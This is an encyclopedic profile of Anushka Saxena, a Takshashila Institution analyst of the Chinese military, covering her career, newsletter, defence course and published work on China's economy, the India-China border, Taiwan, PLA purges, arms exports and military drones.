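# Anushka Saxena: China studies and technology research at the Takshashila Institution

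## Who is Anushka Saxena, and what does she do at the Takshashila Institution?

Anushka Saxena is an Indian analyst of the Chinese military. She is an Associate Fellow in the Geostrategy Programme of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and public policy school in Bengaluru, and a doctoral scholar in the Department of Geopolitics and International Relations at the Manipal Academy of Higher Education. Her Takshashila staff page, *Anushka Saxena*, lists her subjects as the People's Liberation Army and its reforms, relations between China and Taiwan, and India's foreign policy. She curates Takshashila's weekly newsletter on China and teaches most of its course on China's armed forces.

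The Takshashila Institution does research, teaching and publishing, and Saxena's work there includes all three. In a closing note to Kumar and Saxena's *Chinese Economy* (2023), one of her early papers, the institution describes itself as an independent, non-partisan and non-profit centre for research and education in public policy. Its research programmes include geostrategy, advanced biology and economic policy. Its policy school offers courses ranging from short online classes to a 48-week postgraduate programme, and the institution lists nine newsletters by its staff.

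The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, and answers to the Communist Party. Chandramohan (2026), in *China's Military Purges*, a brief for the Chennai Centre for China Studies, writes that this control lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The ground army dominated the other forces until Xi's reforms, which began in 2015. The reforms put the forces in each region under one of five joint headquarters, called theatre commands. In an Indian Express article that the Takshashila Institution carries in summary, Saxena described the aim as a single networked force that can fight under the conditions of the "Information Age".

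The Western Theatre Command matters most to Indian readers because it faces India across the Line of Actual Control, the disputed de facto border. A military standoff began there in April 2020. The Takshashila Institution's *India-China Border* (2023) argued that the standoff had undone the trust the two governments had built since a 1993 border agreement, and that tension would last for the foreseeable future. This partly explains why a policy school in Bengaluru employs someone to follow the Chinese army's reorganisation.

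### Education and earlier posts

Saxena earned an honours degree in history from Lady Shri Ram College for Women, part of the University of Delhi, in 2021. She also has a master's degree in international relations from O.P. Jindal Global University in Sonipat, which Takshashila dates to 2023. Before joining Takshashila, she worked with other Indian think tanks, namely the Observer Research Foundation, the Institute of Chinese Studies, and the Centre for Social and Economic Progress. She also wrote for several institutes closer to the defence establishment, including the Centre for Land Warfare Studies.

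The Institute of Chinese Studies' *Past Interns* lists Saxena among the research interns of 2022-2023. Her profile there, *Anushka Saxena*, lists an article of 4 October 2022 on what Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei meant for the United States, China and Taiwan. Her stated interests at the time were cross-strait relations, Chinese domestic and foreign policy, and maritime geopolitics in the Asia-Pacific, but did not yet include the PLA.

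Her biographies differ on her postgraduate education. In the same profile, the Institute of Chinese Studies said she had finished her "first Masters degree" at Jindal and was an incoming student on the master's programme in Global Governance and Diplomacy at the University of Leeds. The Organisation for Research on China and Asia (ORCA) published the same statement in an author note, with identical wording, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Takshashila's staff page lists only the Jindal master's degree and doesn't mention Leeds. It is unclear whether she took up the place, deferred it or turned it down.

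### When she joined, and as what

None of Saxena's biographies gives the date she joined Takshashila, but her early work there indicates roughly when she started. She and Amit Kumar wrote *Chinese Economy*, a position paper, which is a format that Takshashila revises as events develop. The web version is dated 14 February 2023, but the paper's version history dates version 1.0 to 16 February.

In a footnote to the paper, Kumar and Saxena thank "their colleague, Manoj Kewalramani", for comments, which is evidence that she worked at Takshashila. The footnote appears in version 1.2, dated 5 April 2023, so it shows only that she was a colleague by then. But the recommended citation gives both authors' names with a February date, and it would be odd if she had joined only after writing the paper. She was very probably at Takshashila by the middle of February 2023, four months after the Pelosi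 article. Her master's degree is dated only by year, so she may have started before she graduated.

Her titles since then are harder to put in order because old biographies stay online beside new ones. The earliest title with a firm date is Research Analyst in the Indo-Pacific Studies Programme, which Takshashila used around the Taiwanese presidential election of January 2024 in a notice headed *Anushka Saxena quoted in First Post on the Taiwanese elections*. Two undated biographical notes, both headed *Anushka Saxena*, give the same title. One is on South Asian Voices, which published her work on India's ties with Taiwan, and the other is a Takshashila faculty entry.

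By November 2025 she was a Staff Research Analyst in the same programme. She has that title in the faculty list for that month's run of the Takshashila Institution's defence course, *China's Defence in the New Era*, and on the institution's older, undated staff page, *Anushka Saxena*. Two versions of the *China's Defence in the New Era* page for the November 2026 run place her in the Geostrategy Programme instead, but one lists her as a Staff Research Analyst and the other as an Associate Fellow.

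The first of those two pages lists the date of a midweek webinar as undecided and the second gives the date, so the second page is probably later. If so, the programme was renamed before she was promoted, and both changes came after the November 2025 course. No source gives a day or month for either change. The staff page with the Associate Fellow title is certainly recent, since it lists her blog post on the PLA at 99, an age the PLA reaches in 2026.

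She seems to work with mostly the same people under the programme's new name. Kewalramani chaired the old programme in 2025 and now chairs the Geostrategy Programme, where Kumar has kept the same title. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Indo-Pacific Studies Programme*, the old programme covered events and actors across the Indo-Pacific and India's role among them, with China studies as one of its fields.

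Saxena's doctorate is also a recent addition, appearing in the 2026 faculty lists but not in the 2025 list or on the older staff page. Takshashila names the university and department but not the thesis subject or starting year. The short biography on the earlier of the 2026 course pages lists her subjects as the Chinese military, Taiwan and drones, which shows how her interests have developed since her internship.

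### Her colleagues in China studies

Manoj Kewalramani is the senior figure. He spent eleven years as a journalist in India and China before joining Takshashila, and in 2018 he was an Associate Fellow, the rank Saxena holds now. He wrote *Smokeless War* (2021), a book on China's political, economic and propaganda response to the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Manoj Kewalramani*, he testified in August 2022 on China's zero-Covid policy before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The commission's biography of him, USCC's *Manoj Kewalramani* (2024), also lists a non-resident post at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and a visiting fellowship in Singapore over the winter of 2023-24. His daily newsletter, Tracking People's Daily, covers what the Communist Party's main newspaper prints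 and has over 10,000 subscribers.

Amit Kumar studies the Chinese economy, Chinese technology and India-China relations, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Amit Kumar*. His long-term project is a method for finding the critical weak points in lopsided trade relationships, which he applies to India's trade with China. He too has a Jindal master's degree, in diplomacy, law and business. Saxena has written with him and discussed his work on Takshashila's podcast, All Things Policy. Takshashila Dispatch's *A German Walks Into A Bar*, an issue of the institution's digest, promotes an episode in which they discussed his opinion piece on China's costs in competing with a US-led technology bloc.

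Megha Pardhi, a former research analyst in China studies at Takshashila, studied the PLA's technology before Saxena did. She worked on the PLA's use of artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and quantum computing, and on electronic, cyber and cognitive warfare. Her training was different from Saxena's. The Takshashila Institution's *Megha Pardhi* lists an engineering degree in electronics and telecommunication, a master's in politics, and Mandarin among her languages. She also wrote her own weekly newsletter, China Tech Dispatch, on emerging technologies in the PLA.

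### Eye on China

Saxena's most regular duty is Eye on China, a free newsletter that covers China "from an Indian interests perspective". It began before she joined Takshashila. Kewalramani was already curating it as a weekly brief in 2018, according to a conference biography from that year (NASSCOM Product Conclave's *Manoj Kewalramani*), and was still writing it each week according to a later biography (ORCA's *Manoj Kewalramani*).

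The newsletter then became a team effort. When Kumar and Saxena cited two issues from February 2023, they credited the Indo-Pacific Studies Programme as compiler. The newsletter's own description, preserved in Newsletterly's directory entry *Eye on China*, also credits the programme's team and promises more on Chinese debates about defence, foreign policy, technology and India. At some point Kumar and Saxena took over as joint curators. His Takshashila biography and her South Asian Voices note both use the word "co-curating". Other analysts helped. The Takshashila Institution's *Rakshith Shetty* lists Shetty, who tracked China's green energy capacity, as a contributor. Saxena's current staff page names only her as curator, but she may not write the newsletter alone. Reletter's directory entry *Eye on China* still lists Kumar and the institution as authors beside her, though it may be out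 of date about Kumar, since it also gives her earlier title of Staff Research Analyst.

Eye on China has over 3,000 subscribers, according to the Takshashila Institution. That is less than a third of the number for Kewalramani's daily, and modest for a general newsletter, though perhaps not for one about China written for Indians. Reletter counted 214 issues by October 2026 and put the founding six years earlier. The 2018 biography shows that the brief is older, so the six years probably cover only its time on Substack, where it is now hosted. A weekly newsletter would have published more than 300 issues in that time, so Eye on China has come out about two weeks in every three.

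An issue usually opens with an essay, headed "Worldview Weekly", on the main diplomatic event of the moment. In the autumn of 2026 these essays covered the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit, then India's turn as host of BRICS, and then Xi's visit to the United States. Saxena wrote the last of these. Other sections follow the essay, such as one on Taiwan called "Guarding The Great Wall" in the issue on the Shanghai summit. That issue also carried a notice for a new Takshashila course on the American political system. The newsletter promotes the institution in this way fairly often, and an issue in October 2026 began by announcing that Saxena's own course was open for enrolment. The titles often use puns ("Rag-Tag Red Carpet", "What Cements the BRICS?"), as do those of her blog posts on the Takshashila site.

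### The defence course

The course is *China's Defence in the New Era*, an online introduction to the PLA for officials, officers, journalists, lawyers and students. Takshashila scheduled the latest run for the four Saturdays from 7 to 28 November 2026, with two 90-minute sessions each Saturday and one midweek webinar. Saxena is the main teacher and the contact for applicants.

The two course pages for 2026 divide the teaching differently. On the page that appears to be the later one, Saxena teaches the first two Saturdays alone. The first has a session on whether China counts as a great power and another on the PLA's reorganisation since 2015. The second starts with doctrine and training, and covers the PLA's shift from "informatised" war, which depends on networks and data, to what the Chinese call intelligentisation, the building of AI and autonomy into weapons, command, logistics and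 training. It then covers Xi's anti-corruption purges of officers and arms-makers, and the tension between political loyalty and professional competence in choosing commanders. The 2025 course had no session on purges. Indian writers on China are also discussing them, and in October 2026 Chandramohan asked how they had affected the PLA's capacity for complex operations.

Saxena shares the third Saturday with Kumar. One session covers China's state-owned arms companies and military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, firms and research between the civilian and defence sectors. The other covers the economics of China's security strategy. Takshashila doesn't say who teaches which session, but Saxena probably takes the first and Kumar the second, because the arms industry was Saxena's subject on the 2025 schedule and Kumar's webinar that year closely matches the economics session.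 On the last Saturday Saxena teaches alone again, first on how China might coerce or invade Taiwan, then on the Western Theatre Command and the Indian border. Kewalramani gives the midweek webinar on 11 November, about Xi's plans for the world order.

On the other 2026 page, Kewalramani and Kumar share the second Saturday, and the purges move to a midweek webinar by Saxena. That page separates topic descriptions from their sessions, so it isn't a reliable guide to the details. Saxena teaches most of the course in both versions.

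The course has grown since 2025, when it ran over three Saturdays. Saxena taught all six Saturday sessions that year, and her two colleagues each gave a webinar. The fee has doubled from ₹6,000 to ₹12,000 before tax, and applicants now need an undergraduate degree rather than just a school-leaving certificate. Takshashila has scheduled the next run for 6 to 27 November 2027.

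## What has she published on China, where, and with whom?

Saxena writes research papers for Takshashila and a larger number of articles for newspapers and magazines. The web pages for her papers often omit the authors, but a dated Takshashila list has 19 items under her name between February 2023 and September 2025. She wrote twelve alone and shares credit with Kumar on six. Kewalramani is also credited on two of those six: *Pulse of the People*, on the state of India-China relations, and *Beyond the Himalayas*, a collection of Indian perspectives on China that the three edited.

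### The Chinese economy and the border

In *Chinese Economy*, the oldest paper on the list, Kumar and Saxena asked how well China would recover from its zero-Covid policy and whether foreign companies were leaving. They used official Chinese statistics, forecasts from banks and lenders, and surveys of foreign firms. Most forecasters expected growth of around 5 per cent in 2023. Kumar and Saxena thought the push for quick growth would delay harder reforms, such as fixing local government finances and raising household consumption. They found little general decoupling. In a Japanese survey of 697 firms in China, 93.7 per cent planned to expand or stay as they were. Semiconductors were the clearest exception because of American export controls.

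They noted that India might attract investors who wanted a second base outside China, but they gave it no advice. By August the recovery looked weaker, and *Assessing the Latest Developments in the Chinese Economy* (Saxena, Kumar and Kewalramani, 2023) covered the problem areas, including property, exports, foreign investment and local government debt.

Saxena and Kumar also wrote *India-China Border*, the March 2023 paper on the standoff. In their view, China wanted more than land and was using steady military pressure, short of war, to make India accept an Asia under Chinese leadership. They advised India to prepare its deployments for a long period of tension, invest in electronic and information warfare, build up its navy and work with coalitions against China. They also wanted more of the defence budget to go to equipment and combat capability.

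Their forecast of lasting tension has proved only partly correct. Joshi writes in *Diplomacy, Sanctions, and Military Might* that China eased its blockade in four places and withdrew entirely from two, and that the governments began to re-engage by October 2024. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this the start of a new chapter, and *China's Strategic Reassessment of India* (Sun 2026) also describes improved relations.

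The thaw is consistent with what Saxena and Kumar wrote about China's motives, since a government that applies pressure can also relax it. *China's Coercive Tactics on the Line of Actual Control* (Sehgal and Maan, 2026) still treats the border incidents as coercion. In The Times of India, Saxena welcomed the October 2024 patrolling agreement but saw a "more systemic rift" behind it.

### The Western Theatre Command

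Saxena's *Assessing Operations and 'Jointness' in the PLA Western Theater Command*, published in May 2024, examines how far the Chinese army, air force and rocket force on the other side of that border can fight as one. She uses a standard from a 2013 Chinese military text, under which the services must pool their skills and equipment and share an information network that gives them all the same picture of the battlefield. She relies mostly on Chinese state media, especially the PLA Daily, and also uses US Army manuals and Western research.

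The state media reports she found describe the Chinese military's failures too. In most exercises, the commander announces a mission, units take their positions, and the organisers then introduce a surprise. In August 2018, an anti-aircraft unit in Xinjiang's Tianshan mountains faced simulated aircraft that changed height unpredictably. It failed that part of the test, and the damage assessment showed many of its positions in flames. Earlier that year, inspectors picked soldiers at random from an air force brigade and found that they gave unclear commands and didn't understand the principles behind their tasks. The command has since inspected its headquarters officers first and worked down from there.

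Saxena concluded that the command was improving quickly but that control of the air was its biggest challenge. She cited figures of 250 Indian fighter jets and 157 Chinese ones, with ground forces about equal. The figures come from a March 2020 Harvard study, published a month before the standoff began, so they exclude anything either side moved to the border afterwards.

Much of her evidence also concerns one service at a time. A new water pipe at a radar station and a border patrol digging through snowdrifts show how hard it is to live at that altitude, but they are weak evidence of whether the army and air force can fight together. Her best example of the two services working together is a group of army air-defence battalions that began to join an air force base's chain of command.

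Other Indian analysts have studied the same problem. MP-IDSA's *PLA Western Theatre Command Lays Stress on Joint Operations Capabilities* also reports a preference for joint exercises, and adds that army aviation units operate near the border more often. Shiv Nadar University's *Military Theory System with Chinese Characteristics* describes difficulties particular to this command, including its terrain and internal structure. As an example of the structural problem, Saxena notes that about 15 border defence regiments still answer to their pre-reform local commands.

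She gave India one sentence of advice, which was to keep watching the command and work on countering it. The newspaper version, Saxena's *How to become combat-ready* (2024), ran in the Indian Express that June under a line calling China "miles ahead in army preparedness". That line is stronger than anything in the paper, where she describes a tough contest in the air and reports failed exercises. Editors usually write such lines, so she may not have chosen it.

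### Two papers on Taiwan

Saxena was the sole author of both her main early papers on Taiwan. In *The China-Taiwan Saga* (2023), she asked whether China would take the island by force, and what India should do about it. She drew on opinion polls, government statements and American think-tank research, and found no sign that an invasion was imminent. She argued that a war would damage the trade and investment that China's growth depends on, and that China would then have to govern people who didn't want it there. In one Taiwanese government poll, 83.6 per cent rejected "one country, two systems", Beijing's formula for ruling the island.

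She sometimes overstates her case. She writes that the Taiwanese are no longer willing to identify with their Han Chinese roots, but in the university survey she cites, about a third of respondents called themselves both Taiwanese and Chinese.

She judged that the best outcome for India was for the status quo to continue indefinitely. The Takshashila Institution had already taken this view in *Scenarios for Cross-Strait Tensions* (2021). Saxena added that even a peaceful unification might harm India, because the United States would lose a way to check China. She wanted India to oppose any change to the status quo publicly, persuade developing countries to do the same, and expand trade with Taiwan, especially in semiconductors.

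If China invaded Taiwan, India might also let American warships refuel at its coastal bases. This is hard to reconcile with her closing advice not to turn Taiwan into a security issue, since Beijing would hardly see refuelling as neutral. She was firmer that India shouldn't expect support for Taiwan to make China back down on the Indian border.

An annex lists possible signs of a coming invasion, which she labels speculative. China might gather amphibious ships in its coastal provinces four to six months beforehand, build field hospitals near its bases, withdraw assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and stop people with critical knowledge from leaving the country.

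Her next Taiwan paper, *A Politico-Legal Toolkit to Respond to a Taiwan Straits Conflict* (2024), covers what other governments could do at the United Nations if war came. She worked mainly from treaties, UN resolutions and past legal opinions, and wrote for any country rather than for India alone. She suggests five courses of action:

- dispute China's claim that Taiwan is purely an internal matter;
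- sponsor resolutions in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council;
- seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice;
- defend the legal right to sail through the Taiwan Strait;
- ask the UN human rights office to report on Chinese arms companies.

Much depends on whether Taiwan counts as a state. Saxena argues that it meets the tests in the 1933 Montevideo Convention: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. She admits that lawyers disagree about how much recognition by other countries matters.

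Her historical argument is weaker. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the Allies promised to return Taiwan to the "Republic of China", and she takes this as support for Taipei's government over Beijing's. But the People's Republic didn't exist until 1949, so the Allies can't have been choosing between the two governments.

The same question of status affects whether an attack would be legal. The UN Charter bans the use of force in "international relations", and China would say this ban doesn't apply to Taiwan. The Lieber Institute's *Taiwan's Counter-Lawfare Strategy* cautiously sets out a case that it does.

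Saxena accepts that China could veto sanctions in the Security Council and that the court's advisory opinions aren't binding. She aims to deprive a Chinese campaign of legitimacy. The UP College of Law's *Uniting for Peace in the Taiwan Strait* proposes another way around a veto, using a procedure Saxena doesn't discuss that lets the General Assembly recommend collective action when the Council is deadlocked.

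### Newspapers, magazines and podcasts

Two archive pages from the Takshashila Institution summarise 40 of her articles from 2023 to 2025. About three-quarters appeared in Indian outlets, and about a third were about Taiwan. She wrote 36 of them alone and three with Kewalramani.

In the Indian dailies she often explains a recent event. In The Hindu, for example, she explained the decisions of China's December 2023 economic planning conference. On news sites such as NDTV and Moneycontrol she argues more openly for a position. She also turns her papers into articles, usually soon after they come out. A Moneycontrol article covered the same subject as the UN toolkit. She also wrote a blog post on the PLA's 99th anniversary in August 2026 and made the same argument on NDTV ten days later.

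Her work for foreign outlets is more specialised. For The Diplomat, she wrote about changes to China's state secrets law and about Chinese research ships near India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. In May 2024, she explained in Nikkei Asia why the PLA had split its Strategic Support Force into separate forces for space, cyberspace and information. After China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific that September, she wrote for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that the test was "unusual—but not very unusual", because China had tested shorter-range missiles in many places.

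She also appears on podcasts. In a Takshashila Institution episode about *The China-Taiwan Saga*, Kumar asks her about Taiwanese public opinion, the use of force and the warning signs.

### What the purges mean for the army

Saxena's view of Xi's purges has changed. In 2023, after the defence minister Li Shangfu vanished from public view, she and Kewalramani wrote about China's missing officials for Moneycontrol. According to the Takshashila Institution's summary, they considered many observers' view that rival factions were undermining Xi "likely a misreading", given the power he had built up.

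She gives factions more weight in her later articles. In the Hindustan Times she wrote that Xi's anti-corruption campaign, meant to secure the army's loyalty, had "inadvertently exposed factional divides". She went further in a 2025 article for the Indian Express, writing that investigations of He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and other senior officers had effectively dismantled a "Taiwan-Fujian" faction. Her earlier and later views are compatible, since officers can form factions without threatening Xi. But one of those officers ran the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, so the purge had reached the people who would have to fight there.

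She made that connection in "Xi's purge: Can a divided army fight?", an article in the Singaporean magazine ThinkChina. Beijing was demanding real combat readiness and increasing pressure on Taiwan while its high command was in doubt.

By August 2026 she was treating corruption as one of several unsolved problems in the PLA. In *The Chinese PLA @ 99…*, Saxena (2026) drew on a Politburo study session and the commentary around it to identify slow progress on intelligentisation, corruption and "official airs" among officers, and a failure to put quality before quantity. She repeated the list in her NDTV article, *China's PLA Is Entering A Dangerous New Phase* (2026). Suyash Desai, another Indian analyst of the PLA, described similar problems on a Carnegie Endowment podcast and added a shortage of well-trained personnel.

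All this evidence is indirect. Dismissals and complaints about graft show that Xi is dissatisfied, but not how a brigade would perform in battle. The failed exercises in her Western Theatre Command paper come closer to showing that, but they date from 2018, well before these purges.

### Pressure on Taiwan short of war

In 2024, soon after Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president, Saxena described China's "grey-zone" tactics in The Hindu as a way to frustrate Taiwan continuously without fighting it. Her papers give examples of these tactics. Chinese military flights into Taiwan's air-defence zone rose from around 380 in 2020 to over 600 in 2021, and China later suspended tariff concessions on Taiwanese goods. China also courts Taiwan's remaining diplomatic allies, which numbered 13 in her May 2023 paper and 12 in her February 2024 paper.

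She has also written about Taiwan's exclusion from international bodies. A 1971 UN resolution gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and Beijing cites it as proof that Taiwan is part of China. Saxena argues that the resolution doesn't settle Taiwan's status, and that the World Health Organization has misread it in limiting Taiwan's role. In The Hindu in 2025, she described how Taiwan's opposition, with 52 of the 113 seats in parliament, had blocked Lai's government.

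Her 2025 article in the Indian Express also covered new Chinese landing vessels and a large exercise around the island. Some news outlets were then predicting an invasion within six months, which did not happen, and she treated these predictions as speculation that fed public anxiety.

In September 2026, Saxena returned to the question of timing in *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question*. Many American officials had named 2027, the PLA's centenary, as the year of danger for Taiwan. Saxena (2026) argues that 2027 is "a capability milestone rather than a campaign date", and that the US intelligence community has since backed away from the more alarming interpretation. She describes three possible campaigns as parts of a "coercion ladder".

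*Deterring an Attack on Taiwan*, a Stanford University study, also describes a full invasion as only the most extreme of China's military options, but adds that Beijing would use force once it judged that the peaceful routes had closed and its chances of success were at their best. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which Saxena cites in her first Taiwan paper, similarly allows force if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out, so grey-zone pressure that fails could bring a war closer.

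### Arms exports and Pakistan

Just before India struck targets in Pakistan in May 2025, Saxena wrote on NDTV that Chinese analysts were backing Pakistan more openly than their government was. The strikes, which India called Operation Sindoor, came after gunmen killed civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir. Pakistan fought back with Chinese-made equipment, which made Chinese weapons a pressing subject in India.

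She and Kewalramani followed this with an NDTV article on 17 June about China's arms exports. They described sales to Pakistan as part of a wider system of military production and diplomacy, in which China makes export versions of its major weapons. Political problems and doubts about quality still put many buyers off, and China remained a less popular supplier than the United States, Russia or France. But its market was growing, which they thought had significant implications for India.

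Saxena has continued to write about the subject on her own. In January 2026 she wrote an article for NDTV on Venezuela, whose Chinese-made weapons had failed to keep American forces away. She contrasted Beijing's silence about that failure with its praise for Pakistan's air defences after Operation Sindoor. In February she argued that Pakistan was overselling the JF-17, a fighter it builds with China, because "interoperability is not exportable, nor is effective warfighting capability". In March she wrote about China's quieter military help for Iran.

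The Hoover Institution (2026) sees India's operation against Pakistan as a reason for concern about China, although India got the better of the fighting and some people hoped this meant that the PLA was weaker than it looked. An Indian reader might also find these articles comforting, but Saxena's point about the JF-17 supports Hoover's caution. If a fighter is only as good as the networks and training behind it, Pakistan's record with the JF-17 is a poor guide to what the PLA could do with its own fighters.

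## What has she written about military technology and AI?

Most of Saxena's writing on military technology is about Chinese drones and how much they can do without a human operator. She began publishing on the subject in autumn 2023, and nearly all of this work refers to two Chinese policies, intelligentisation and military-civil fusion.

China plans to modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three overlapping phases, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The phases are mechanisation, informatisation (the move to networks and data) and, last, intelligentisation (the adoption of AI and autonomy). In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation and to achieve basic mechanisation by 2020. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*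 (2026) that the PLA's most ambitious aim is to match or pass American military capabilities by mid-century.

China uses military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the military, to speed this up. Xi heads the party commission in charge of the policy, which was set up in January 2017, according to Saxena's *China's Approach to Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Drone Autonomy* (2023). One of her examples is the PLA's logistics force working with the courier companies SF Express and Jingdong Express to fly supplies to troops in Tibet.

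She thought drones were an obvious field for the policy because China had a world-class civilian drone industry and a military one that was "only starting up". Her description of the military industry is hard to reconcile with the rest of her study, which describes China's armed drone exports and its drone units in all five theatre commands.

### The review of *Four Battlegrounds*

In *The Quest for Supremacy and Sagacity in AI*, Saxena (2023) reviewed *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. The review is an early statement of her views on AI, from the time of GPT-4, and much of it relays Scharre's own views.

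Scharre's four battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions. Saxena draws a lesson about data for India, which has the world's largest population and so a lot of potential training data. Quantity isn't enough, because a model trained on people from one region may work badly elsewhere. The United States can attract research talent from around the world. Scharre expected the cost of computing power to rise until only governments could afford it, and wanted governments to start investing.

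The United States and China differ most in their institutions. Saxena writes that Washington has to create incentives for what the Chinese party-state can compel. In 2019 an employee of Clarifai, an American AI firm, wrote to her boss to protest against the company's work for the Pentagon. Scharre notes that Chinese tech workers who criticised their government in this way would risk jail.

Saxena saw AI splitting into two camps, one led by China and attractive to authoritarian governments, and the other led by democracies. Her evidence was that Japan and the Netherlands had backed American export controls on chip technology, and that countries such as Zimbabwe and Egypt were willing to import China's surveillance methods. This is stronger evidence of a divide over chips and policing than of one over AI as a whole.

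Scharre thought India and China would have to honour their existing confidence-building measures, which are meant to keep border incidents from growing into war, before they could cooperate on military AI. Saxena called this "easier said than done", since China had shown little willingness to take India's interests into account. She also thought bilateral cooperation wasn't enough and that AI needed multilateral governance, though her examples were smaller arrangements, such as the cyber group of the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia).

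### Drones and swarms

Saxena's 2023 drone study compares China's ambitions with what its drones could do at the time. The government's 2017 plan for AI named autonomous unmanned systems as a key technology, and the PLA's main strategy textbook of 2020 called unmanned systems increasingly indispensable. But according to a 2023 Chinese industry report that she quotes, most military drones still flew by simple remote control or on a pre-programmed route, and couldn't cope with unexpected situations.

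The report's remedy was to let AI run the "kill chain", the six steps of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing a target. A drone that could do all six itself wouldn't have to wait for a signal from the ground.

Her examples of existing autonomy are much more limited. The WJ-700, a large drone that China has sold to Algeria, can check its own equipment and take off and land at the press of a button, with a human supervising. The research ship Zhu Hai Yun, which carries smaller drones, can navigate by itself but needs people on board to manage its energy. A Chinese paper reported that an AI pilot had beaten human pilots in close combat, but in a simulation.

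She expected more from swarms, in which many drones coordinate to achieve one objective. EHang, a private company in Guangzhou, flew 1,000 illuminated drones at a festival in 2016 and 1,374 in 2018. CETC, a state-owned defence group, increased its swarms from 67 fixed-wing drones in 2016 to 200 in 2020, and that year released a video of 48 attack drones launched together to overwhelm a target.

EHang's drones landed themselves when they fell out of sync. Saxena took this as evidence of AI, though a simple preset rule can do the same thing. In her next long paper on drones, she was more careful and wrote only that EHang "claimed" its swarms used AI.

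She turned this research into an article on swarming, which Daily Asian Age reprinted as *Drones Unleashed* (2023). According to the original headline, the PLA had mastered the technique, but she writes in the text that China "has not yet mastered" it for military use. She lists the obstacles, including jamming and the radio link between a swarm and its ground station. If anything, she understates them. She concludes that "a few drones" in a swarm may lose their place, but in the 2018 display EHang blamed interference with the satellite positioning of 496 drones, more than a third of the total.

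Her fullest argument about drones is in the Takshashila Institution's *Traffic in the Air* (2024), a working paper for an internal conference. The web version names no author, but whole passages match her 2023 study word for word, so it is very probably hers. She first argues that "unmanned" is misleading, because every drone depends on pilots, ground crew, data-link managers and people who authorise strikes. A drone's price therefore leaves out much of its cost.

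Her figures only partly support this. She prices a group of four American Reaper drones at about $40 million and their pilots' pay at $200,000 a year, about half of one per cent of the drones' price. Training, ground crews and care for injured veterans would add to the personnel costs, but she never totals them.

She also argues that drones are "only evolutionary, and not revolutionary", and that they can't replace fighters, bombers or artillery. When Russian air defences began shooting down Ukraine's Turkish-made TB-2 drones, Ukraine withdrew them from active service for more than a year and sent out more operators with small, cheap drones, which Russia soon copied. Her evidence from Ukraine stops in early 2024.

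She adds that the two armies in Ukraine flew drones in "stacks" rather than swarms. In a stack, several operators each fly their own drone at a different altitude to avoid collisions. In a true swarm, the drones would coordinate among themselves under one person, which would remove much of the cost of operators. She doubts that even a swarm could match an artillery salvo, because small drones carry small payloads.

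The 2024 paper repeats an episode from the 2023 study with a different ending. In 2020, the PLA tested drones to carry hot food and medicine to mountain posts in Tibet. In the study, altitude and bad weather destabilised the drones, and the operators said afterwards that they needed to judge terrain, wind and temperature together. In the paper, the operators judged these conditions well and the delivery succeeded. The second version is closer to what the PLA would want told, though Saxena attributes it to the army's own report.

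She wrote that fully autonomous drones existed only as experiments, and that keeping a human in the loop was the only acceptable way to fight. She expected AI-enabled drones and swarms to become central in "a decade or so". That forecast may prove too slow, as within months she was writing about the Orca, a 500-tonne unmanned Chinese warship on show at the Zhuhai air show. She wrote in the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* that the Orca could reportedly hunt and attack submarines by itself. "If true," she wrote, it might transform China's undersea warfare.

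She worries that such weapons may choose the wrong target and leave the operator little control once an attack has begun. Soldiers could then suffer "moral injury" from killings they never really decided on. She advises countries to write an ethics code and prepare legal arguments in defence of their swarms. This advice assumes that they will have swarms, and she doesn't ask for a ban.

Her latest article on the subject, *'Hellish Difficulty'*, was published by NDTV on 11 May 2026 and covers the GJ-21, a stealth combat drone for ships. An unofficial photograph of the drone began circulating on 30 April. The title comes from a Chinese description of how hard it is to launch a drone by catapult from a short deck and catch it with a wire. In 2023, Saxena wrote that China's next assault ship, the Type 076, would probably launch jet-powered combat drones from an electromagnetic catapult. The first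 Type 076 now has the catapult, and one Chinese analyst thinks the ship could carry up to 19 GJ-21s.

She argues that Indian readers should pay attention to the drone because it has a reported attack radius of up to 1,500 kilometres and its land-based version appeared at the Shigatse air base in Tibet in 2025. She also notes its low price, a little over $30 million against as much as $80 million for a J-35 fighter, but the two aircraft do different jobs, and she warned against this kind of comparison in 2024. She lists several weaknesses: limited AI-enabled control, poor engines, personnel who are slow to adapt to new equipment, and a manufacturer whose last two chairmen lost their jobs over corruption.

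### India's own drones and commands

India bans Chinese military drones and drone components. In 2023 Saxena treated the ban as a problem for China, whose drone-makers were also losing access to the United States and Russia. But the figure she gave for Russia, 37 drones worth about $103,000 over five months, is too small to hurt those companies.

By 2024, India's ban on Chinese drone components was hurting Indian companies. In *One Year On, Should India Revisit its Drone Components Ban?*, Saxena and her co-author Satya S. Sahu report that over 70 per cent of the materials crucial to India's drone assembly lines came from China. In June 2024, the defence ministry warned selected manufacturers, including Dhaksha Unmanned Systems and Garuda Aerospace, against using Chinese parts. Both companies denied acting in bad faith, but the ministry suspended an order for 200 drones from Dhaksha while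 it investigated. Saxena and Sahu took this as a message that national security comes before the companies' profits.

She also wrote *Assessing the Global and Local Landscape of 'Critical Technologies'*, a paper on which technologies count as "critical", with Shambhavi Naik, Amit Kumar and Saurabh Todi, according to Takshashila's research list. The list also includes a policy brief on sharing supply-chain data and a journal article on India's space policy and counter-space capabilities, without naming their authors. She probably worked on both, since she wrote or co-wrote the other seven items on the list.

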